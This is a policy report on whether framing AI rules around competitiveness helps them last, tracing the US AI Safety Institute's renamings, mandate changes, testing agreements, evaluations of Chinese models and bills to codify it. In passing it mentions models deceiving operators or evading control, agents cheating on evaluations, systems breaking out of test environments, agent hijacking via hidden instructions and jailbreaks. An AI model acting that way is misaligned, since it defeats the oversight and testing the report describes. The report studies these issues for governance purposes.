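# Competitiveness framing and the durability of AI governance

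## Three reasons given for AI rules, and what makes a rule last

AI governance is the collection of laws, technical standards, public bodies and company promises that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments have built much of it since 2023. A policy's frame is the reason officials give for it in public. AI policy has three common frames. Officials who use the safety frame present AI rules as a way to protect people from accidents, misuse and loss of control. Those who use the security frame present them as a defence against hostile states, criminals and attacks. Those who use the competitiveness frame present AI policy as a source of growth, innovation, market leadership and influence over technical standards.

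The way a policy is framed affects who supports it and what officials put into it. Since early 2025 the competitiveness frame has gained ground, above all in Washington, and people who want AI rules to last have had to decide whether to adopt it. They worry that a measure could last a long time as economic policy but lose most of its safety content. Safety content here means the duties and practices meant to prevent serious harm, such as testing, incident reporting and limits on release, whatever they are called.

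Pre-release testing, in which a government or an outside body examines an AI model before the public can use it, can fit all three frames. Under the safety frame, the purpose is to prevent a disaster, so testers look for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model might deceive its operators, and a bad result ought to delay release. Under the security frame, the purpose is to deny enemies an advantage, so testers concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks and may keep the results secret. Under the competitiveness frame, the purpose is to earn the trust of customers such as hospitals and foreign ministries, which are more willing to buy a model that someone independent has checked. Earning trust is a good reason to publish results in a common format but a weak reason to run a test that no customer has asked for.

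President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used all three frames. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, lists as its first principle that AI must be safe and secure, and as its second that innovation and competition will let the United States lead. The order focused most on large general models that could help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. Weapons and cyberattacks belong to the security frame, and evading human control belongs to the safety frame.

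### The argument for competitiveness and the reply

The case for the competitiveness frame is political. Fewer people oppose growth than oppose regulation. Both major American parties champion technological leadership, so a new president has less reason to disown a programme with that label. A firm that has built its products around a standard, or uses a test result to sell them, would lose out if the standard disappeared, so it will lobby to keep it.

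Published versions of this argument tend to be advice about one institution, the AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Commerce Department set up in 2023 inside its standards agency, NIST. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the institute's work, calling it key to American leadership in secure and trustworthy AI. David Robusto, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, expected at least a new name stressing innovation and American leadership, and hoped the work would continue under it. The institute had the support from business users that this argument relies on, as more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had asked Congress to authorise it. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming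 AI Security* went further and called debate over naming a waste of time, so long as the institute kept working on both misuse and technical risks.

The claim about fewer opponents holds better for officials and firms than for voters. In the survey experiments of *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in every country preferred safety to innovation as the aim of AI rules, and political ideology did not shape support for regulation. Respondents give up nothing by choosing an answer in a survey, and their answers do not show whether they would change their vote over AI. Still, the safety frame does not seem unpopular. Even in Washington, AI safety has been a rare issue on which the parties have some agreement, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

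Critics of the competitiveness frame doubt that its business supporters will stay. Firms back a rule while it brings them customers or spares them something worse, and may stop when it costs them money. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a federal testing regime, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined in detail, hints at this. The proposal was far more specific about preemption (federal law overriding state law) than about measurement methods, thresholds or who would do the assessing. A company that supports testing largely to get preemption has less reason to defend the tests once it has preemption.

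Critics also argue that the competitiveness frame itself gives governments a reason to cut AI rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race but disputes the supposed benefits of deregulation. He argues that leads do not last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules need not slow firms down and that removing them gives adversaries dangerous tools. His point about firms is the weakest because, as his footnote acknowledges, much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. He is also asking whether cutting rules is beneficial, not how long rules survive. His most useful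 evidence on durability is the record of politicians using the frame, such as Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) apply the same worry to the institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. They quote his explanation: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." They also sorted the 10,068 public comments on the administration's planned AI strategy and found that 41 per cent of submissions from big technology companies favoured acceleration, while close to 94 per cent of civil society respondents put the public interest, responsible AI and safety first. Because they wrote within weeks of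 the renaming, their evidence covers what officials and commenters wanted, and the centre's later work may or may not confirm their worry.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as lasting. The Center for AI Policy would be satisfied with an office that changed its name but kept its tests, while Carvão and colleagues think an office that stays open with different priorities has already lost something.

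### What survived Executive Order 14110

Durability here means survival through a change of government or political mood. It must be judged separately for a measure's name, the organisation that runs it, its legal authority, its budget and its safety content. In the case of Executive Order 14110, some of these lasted and others did not.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the revoking text in the Federal Register, opens with a complaint about "radical practices" across the government. It revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to a follow-up order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *AI tug-of-war*, treated the revocation as fulfilling a campaign pledge, since the 2024 Republican platform had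 called the order "dangerous".

Executive Order 14179 introduced the competitiveness frame three days later. It made "America's global AI dominance" official policy and had officials review everything done under Biden's order so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with that policy (Federal Register, 2025). By December 2025, Trump was calling Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Abiri's point that the frame serves as a reason to cut rules fits this sequence well, although Trump had already revoked Biden's order without needing that reason.

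The duties on companies ended. Under the Defense Production Act, a statute about industry's role in national defence, Biden had directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of adversarial safety tests. The interim threshold was training that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the department proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not made it final when Trump froze new regulations. A companion rule, proposed in January 2024, would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models, and it was also frozen.

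The AI Safety Institute continued because it relied on older Commerce Department powers and only helped carry out Biden's order. Guidance that NIST had already published remained available. The order had no budget of its own to lose, since a president cannot appropriate money.

The most instructive of the surviving rules is the guidance on how federal agencies themselves use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies, issued it in 2024 and replaced it in April 2025. Friedler (2026) describes the Biden and Trump memos as binding on agencies and as built from the same main parts: a governance structure, agency strategies and minimum risk practices. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares them in more detail. Before an agency deploys AI in a "high-impact" use, one that affects people's rights, safety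 or access to services, it must still test the system and write an impact assessment. After deployment, it must monitor performance and allow for human intervention. Agencies that exempt a system must now disclose the waiver publicly, which is stricter than before. The new memo is looser in other ways. Its list of high-impact uses leaves out election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent, and the compliance deadline moved from December 2024 to April 2026.

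Each agency also kept its chief AI officer, a post that at least 57 agencies had filled by July 2024, but the job now puts less emphasis on safety. ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) quotes the new memo's call for "change agents and AI advocates" who remove barriers to innovation, although they must still mitigate risks in high-impact uses.

The rules that survived therefore bound the government, while those that ended would have bound companies. This fits the critics' expectation that safeguards will be dropped where they burden business. But the company rules were also unfinished, and the agency rules had a Republican precedent, since Trump had signed an order in 2020 with principles for trustworthy federal use of AI.

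### Research on how agencies and programmes end

Government agencies often end, contrary to the folk wisdom that they live for ever. An early count by Herbert Kaufman seemed to support that belief, as only 27 of 421 agencies had ended by the 1970s, but his sample left out any that had come and gone between his two dates. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) covers the 426 American agencies that were created between 1946 and 1997 and were large enough to appear in the federal government's own manual. Of these, 251 had ended by the close of the period. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

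Lewis then used a survival model, like those used in medical trials, to estimate what changes an agency's risk of being abolished in a given year. The risk is about 67 per cent higher when the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It is about twice as high when one party holds both Congress and the White House as it is under divided government. When control of both passes from one party to the other, the risk rises by 236 per cent. Agencies that Congress created by statute are about half as likely to end as those that a president or minister created by executive action.

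By these measures the AI Safety Institute was in a bad position in January 2025. It had no statute of its own, and the new president came from the other party, which also controlled Congress. But Lewis's method would have missed most of what happened next. He counted an agency as dead if it vanished with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, and his data excluded small offices. His figures also don't measure what the surviving agencies went on to do.

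A 2010 paper by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined programmes rather than agencies, following federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said they found that a programme has a four to five per cent chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would do so within the decade. Every AI measure that governments have adopted since 2023 is still less than ten years old, and Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months.

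Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why reforms come undone by following six American reforms after enactment, in taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) describes them as serving the general public without powerful interest groups behind them, a description that also fits most AI safety rules. Patashnik argues that the reforms that last destroy the old arrangement of agencies, committees and lobbies around an issue and leave a new set of interests in its place. After airline deregulation took hold, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board closed in 1985, and airlines that might have wanted their old protections back no longer had a regulator to ask.

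This is the best academic support for the business-users argument, but it applies only when firms have sunk money into an arrangement and would find it expensive to leave, which is why they defend it. A voluntary test that a developer can skip next year doesn't give firms that reason to defend it.

Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, is the standard example of a policy that created its own supporters. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident its beneficiaries would mobilise to protect it, and they call the programme a tremendous political success. It also had support from both parties at the outset, as Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of ‘Reform’* (2010) points out, so its beneficiaries were not the only reason for that success. A study of American state referendums, *How long do policy changes matter*, found no evidence that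 policies build their own support over time. The explanation that best fitted its data was that people stop thinking about an issue once the vote is over, which would not protect a rule that stays in the news.

### Frame, legal form and party change together

Executive Order 14110 relied heavily on the safety frame, existed only by executive decision, and was signed by a Democrat. Any of the three could explain why it was rescinded, and Lewis's results give good reason to suspect the legal form and the party. A single case like this cannot isolate the effect of the frame. The 78 simultaneous rescissions also point away from the frame, since they covered subjects unrelated to AI safety. So does the loss of the reporting duty, which rested on a national defence statute. The Council on Foreign Relations thought in early 2025 that Trump might keep much of Biden's national security memorandum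 on AI, because it promoted American leadership, but still cut its reporting requirements.

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison for Biden's 2023 safety order is Executive Order 14141, which he signed in his last week in office. It had the same legal form, but it focused on building the infrastructure that American economic competitiveness in AI would need. Trump revoked it in July 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, and replaced it with his own order on data centres. He had revoked the safety order six months earlier. Two orders are too few to tell whether that gap reflects a small advantage for the competitiveness frame or whether party of origin matters more.

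## The US testing centre at NIST and its changes of name

The AI Safety Institute outlasted Executive Order 14110 but has since been renamed twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has no power to regulate AI companies. At the first change, NIST (2025) confirmed that the unit would remain within the agency, and it is still there.

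The institute's new name nearly kept the word "safety". Days before Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. Lutnick then chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his statement, carried in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He had sounded friendlier to the old purpose a week earlier, at an awards ceremony on 27 May. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported him saying that people wanted somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?", and adding that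 the government was "not going to regulate it".

### How the mandate changed in 2025

No statute lists the institute's tasks. Its founding mandate comes from the Commerce Department's announcement of 1 November 2023 and the work that the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) had assigned to NIST two days earlier. Lutnick's June 2025 statement lists six tasks, which SSTI, an American science policy non-profit, reprinted in full.

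| Subject | Institute, 2023 | Centre, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
| Dangerous abilities | Benchmarks for abilities that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity | Unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones | Kept, but narrower |
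| Developers | Guidelines for developers' own adversarial tests, then testing agreements from 2024 | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Other agencies | Joint work on testing with the Energy Department and others | Joint methods and tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies | Kept and widened |
| Test environments | Facilities where researchers can study emerging risks | Nothing | Dropped |
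| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Nothing | Dropped |
| Effects on society | Work on the known impacts of AI | Nothing | Dropped |
| Foreign AI systems | Nothing | Tests of adversaries' systems for ability, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| International work | Shared standards with allies | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign rules, and US dominance of standards | New purpose |

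Three of the six tasks from 2025 continue earlier work: the guidelines and voluntary standards, the agreements and tests, and the coordination with other agencies. Even the emphasis on national security predates Trump's return to office. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, to test models for national security risks.

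The other three tasks are new. Two concern foreign AI systems, and the third is to represent American interests against foreign regulation. The institute's international work had been more cooperative. In 2024 the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The network still publishes, but its name has also dropped the word "safety", and NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

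The largest cut is to the coverage of harm to society. The opening of Biden's order lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, the displacement of workers, weaker competition and risks to national security as dangers of irresponsible AI use. The 2025 statement's examples of the "demonstrable risks" that the centre should focus on are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which all fall under national security.

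Loss of control, which Biden's order had counted among the main dangers, is a less clear case. The 2025 statement mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, where officials fear a foreign developer has planted a backdoor. Backdoor tests are meant to find sabotage by people, whereas the safety frame also covers a model that deceives its developers without anyone intending it. The centre could use the word "demonstrable" as a reason to leave such risks out, but the word doesn't rule out work on them.

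### Tasks from the AI Action Plan

Some of what the June statement left out came back seven weeks later in America's AI Action Plan, the administration's national strategy. The plan gave the centre these tasks, several of them shared with other agencies:

- evaluate frontier models, meaning the most capable general models of the day, for national security risks in partnership with their developers;
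- assess adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence, and compare them with American systems;
- study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish the results where appropriate;
- publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI for themselves, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share methods;
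- work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a programme in interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack;
- help American developers protect their models from hackers and insiders;
- bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams.

The DARPA programme matters most for safety because it covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and AI control, the search for safeguards that would hold even if a model worked against its operators. Both bear on the loss-of-control problem, which the June statement omitted. However, the plan puts DARPA in charge of the programme, with the centre as a partner.

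The plan's incident task aims to keep the impact on critical services or infrastructure small when AI systems fail, as quoted on a slide in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). Raunak works at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Cihon at the centre. Failures can include accidents as well as attacks, so this task reflects the safety frame more than most others on the list.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

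The second change of name followed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), agencies must use the new terms in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants.

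The legal meaning stayed the same. *AI by any other name?*, by the lawyer Dickey, explains that the order borrows the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set, and is broad enough to include a spam filter. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition of the new term for Congress and to advise on whether it should replace "AI" in statute. Until Congress acts, "SI" in a press release refers to the same systems as "AI" in a statute.

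The name change had little to do with policy towards the technology. Trump had argued at the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made it sound fake. Stanciuc reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the former. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI" in early December, although Trump had called anyone who avoided the new term "the enemy".

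By the day after the order, NIST had changed the title of its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*. The mandate on the page of its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of references to the Information Technology Laboratory. The 2025 renaming brought three new tasks and several losses, but the 2026 renaming brought neither.

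### Agreements with AI developers

The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested new models from both companies before release. The tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

On 5 May 2026 three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to let the centre evaluate their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced this as an expansion of the centre's work with industry. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the companies may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards for national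 security evaluations. Testers need such versions to find out what a model can do, because the public version may refuse a dangerous request that the underlying model could fulfil.

MeriTalk, an outlet that covers federal technology, reported that the centre also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements kept their original purpose of testing models before release, and the number of participating companies rose from two to five. All the agreements are voluntary. Officials cannot block a release, although their reviews will probably influence how and when models reach the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

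The Examiner attributed the expansion to alarm in Washington over the abilities of frontier models, especially Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. This weakens the case that the competitiveness framing made the testing grow, because the centre had been framed that way since June 2025 but the new agreements came only after a security scare.

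### Evaluations of Chinese models

The model evaluations NIST has listed by name since the June 2025 change concern Chinese systems. The first, in September 2025, compared several DeepSeek models with American ones and measured how often they repeated Communist Party narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in November 2025 and covered a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, two GLM models from the Beijing company Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. These Chinese models are all open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run them.

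To compare models of different ages, the centre adapts item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability on one scale. In the centre's reports, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it would succeed about 91 per cent of the time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) used benchmarks in five domains and put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

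GLM-5.2 came closer. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability in June 2026 was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and its cyber ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2 would help to develop attack software and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, though it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. The centre cautioned that people who run any open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

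The centre's test of Kimi K3, in which Britain's AI Security Institute took part, is a good example of its methods. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

One part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model starts from a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, and its score depends on how far it gets. Early milestones include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, whereas the most cyber-capable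 models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The other part was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two best models did so six and seven times.

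The completion rates come from so few attempts that the average step is a more reliable comparison. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The testers acknowledged that the network was also easier than a real one. It had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open. The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. The gap is therefore probably narrower for a criminal choosing a tool than it is in these results.

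A safety institute would have run these tests too. The British institute, which has since replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, ran them jointly, and the 2024 tests of American models already covered cyber ability. The choice of subjects and some of the context reflect the new mandate. The full GLM-5.2 report, NIST (2026), covers Z.ai's stock market listing and the company's $7 billion value at the time, which have no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. It is also hard to imagine the old institute measuring how closely DeepSeek followed the party line.

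The public also learns less about American models. In 2024 the American and British institutes published results from their joint tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. NIST's list since June 2025 mentions joint work with American developers, but it includes no comparable report on pre-release testing of a named American model. Such tests may well be happening in private. Secrecy is consistent with the security framing, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are thorough or whether developers act on the findings.

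### Guidance and standards

The centre has also continued to write guidance on testing AI. NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, about validity, transparency and reproducibility in AI evaluation. Other documents cover the statistics of benchmark scores and the monitoring of AI after release. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, to develop methods for testing AI before agencies deploy it and for measuring its performance afterwards. This work would have suited a safety institute, though its stated purpose here is the confident adoption of AI.

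The agent standards initiative of early 2026 fits the competitiveness frame best. AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as writing software or booking travel. NIST wants people to adopt them with confidence, and wants agents to work securely for their users and to interoperate. The centre is most likely to gain the business supporters that advocates of the frame count on through this initiative. The initiative also has safety content. In January 2025, the institute had studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

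Two publications from autumn 2026 go further towards the old safety agenda. One sets out key practices for incident readiness and response during the training and evaluation of models. The public does not yet have access at that stage, so an incident could be the theft of a model or a system breaking out of its test environment, but not misuse by an ordinary customer. Such a breakout is a central worry of researchers who study loss of control. The other publication, a post on the centre's research blog about agents that cheat on evaluations, is relevant to the same worry, since officials learn little from a test if the model can score well without doing the task.

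The other publication is a draft on uplift, the extra success people have at a task when they use AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the draft for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. In a typical uplift study, researchers give the same task to one group with an AI model and another with only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare the results. A benchmark can show that a model answers questions about pathogens correctly, but not whether a novice could use the answers. The draft is therefore relevant to a central fear in Biden's order, that AI would help non-experts make weapons. Such guidance would certainly have suited a safety institute, but it was published under the centre's third name, 17 months after "safety" was removed from the title.

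### Whether the core mission continued

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the 2025 change. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to the centre's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of both domestic and foreign models. Carvão and colleagues, by contrast, saw a change of priorities.

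The record since then supports Carson on testing. The centre still examines models for cyber and biological dangers, has agreements with more companies than the institute had, and is writing the kind of methods the institute set out to write. Lutnick's refusal to regulate did not remove any power, because the institute never had the power to regulate either.

Carvão and colleagues were right about the breadth of the centre's work. Its mandate no longer covers bias, fraud, disinformation or the authentication of AI-generated content, and its main outputs since June 2025 do not address them. Whether this counts as a loss of safety depends on how safety is defined. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophic misuse would see little damage, but someone who worries about discrimination or deepfakes has lost a federal body that was supposed to work on them. The evidence on loss of control is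 mixed, because the mandate does not mention it but the centre has done some relevant research.

Carson's group also asked Congress to make sure that the centre had enough resources and authority. It has had trouble with both.

### Money, leadership and control

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal year 2026, the same ceiling it had set for the institute in 2024, before the change of government and the first change of name. The centre now has more tasks and tests models from more companies, but it still exists only by executive decision. Bills to write it into law have not yet passed.

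The centre's leadership has been less stable than its funding. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office. Chris Fall became director just before the centre announced the May 2026 agreements, and he resigned in July after three months.

In October the White House moved to take closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, described a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, at about the time Fall took over. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and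 wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

The plan suggests that the centre has become more important. The centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and the White House had addressed the security of advanced AI in Executive Order 14409 in June. But the move would remove some of the protection that NIST offers. Most NIST staff are career scientists who stay when the president changes, while Kratsios and Cairncross are political appointees whose successors the next president will choose.

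## Bills to write the US testing centre into law

Congress did not have to vote on either of the centre's name changes, or on the plan to move its senior officials to the White House. The Commerce Department set up the centre by announcement and could close it the same way. If Congress wrote the centre into statute, a later administration would need another act of Congress to abolish it. Lewis's survival figures suggest that this protection is worth having.

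A statute would protect the budget less well, because Congress authorises the sum a programme may receive and then separately appropriates the money it can spend. Congress funded the centre for 2026 without an authorising statute in place, and it could also pass one and then appropriate less than it authorised.

### The bills of 2024 and 2026

Members of both parties tried to write the institute into law in 2024. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, led the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which kept the name AI Safety Institute. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), which would have dropped "safety" from the name, a change Lutnick made nine months later. Both bills cleared committee, but neither got a floor vote before that Congress ended.

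Three bills followed in 2026. Young and Cantwell introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3952, on 26 February with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a package that also covers research, jobs and deepfakes. Obernolte introduced another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363.

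| | 2024 bills | S. 3952 (Young, Cantwell) | American Leadership in AI Act (Lieu) | H.R. 9363 (Obernolte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's name | AI Safety Institute (Senate); Center for AI Advancement and Reliability (House) | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Main duties | Measurement research, testing, support for standards | Best practices for assessing AI, adversarial testing, authentication of AI content, safeguards against weapons misuse | Benchmarks and best practices for reliable, secure and safe AI | Security of models, tests for national and economic security risks, comparisons with adversaries' systems |
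| Testing of companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Money authorised | $10 million for 2025 (House) | No sum in the centre's section | $10 million for 2027 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 |
| Stated purpose | American leadership in AI | Innovation, and the success of companies of all sizes | American leadership in evaluating AI, including its safety | Measurement of security risks, and American leadership |

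The sponsors were using the language of competitiveness before the institute was renamed. Cantwell presented the 2024 Senate bill as a way to keep American leadership in AI, even though the institute it would have written into law still had "safety" in its name.

All three 2026 texts predate Trump's "super intelligence" order, so each would replace the centre's present name. Two would restore the name that Lutnick chose in 2025. Obernolte's bill swaps "Standards" for "Security", which keeps the initials CAISI. The swap may have come late in drafting, because a clerical line at the end of the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

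S. 3952 sets no end date for the centre, but sunset clauses would end Lieu's section on it after six years and Obernolte's after five. These clauses remove much of the advantage of having a statute, because the centre's supporters would have to win a vote to keep it in law, whereas opponents of a statutory body normally have to win one to abolish it. Expiry wouldn't necessarily close the centre, which has run without a statute since 2023, but it would leave the centre without statutory protection, as it is today.

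### Safety content in the duty lists

The first duties that H.R. 9363 lists are to evaluate and improve the security of AI systems and to reduce "any risk of misuse". The bill does not use the word "safety". Most of the seven threats it names are attacks, such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards; model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it; and serialisation attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model. The centre would also test models, by agreement with their developers, for risks to national or economic security, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

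That list has no separate entry for accidents or for models that deceive their operators without an attacker's help, but the bill leaves room for work on both. It includes robustness and interpretability among the subjects for voluntary standards. It also calls for an annual report covering abilities that AI systems might "plausibly possess" in coming years, if they bear on national or economic security. The centre's general task is to measure risks "including" those to national and economic security, which doesn't rule out others. The bill would therefore allow a director to study loss of control but not require it.

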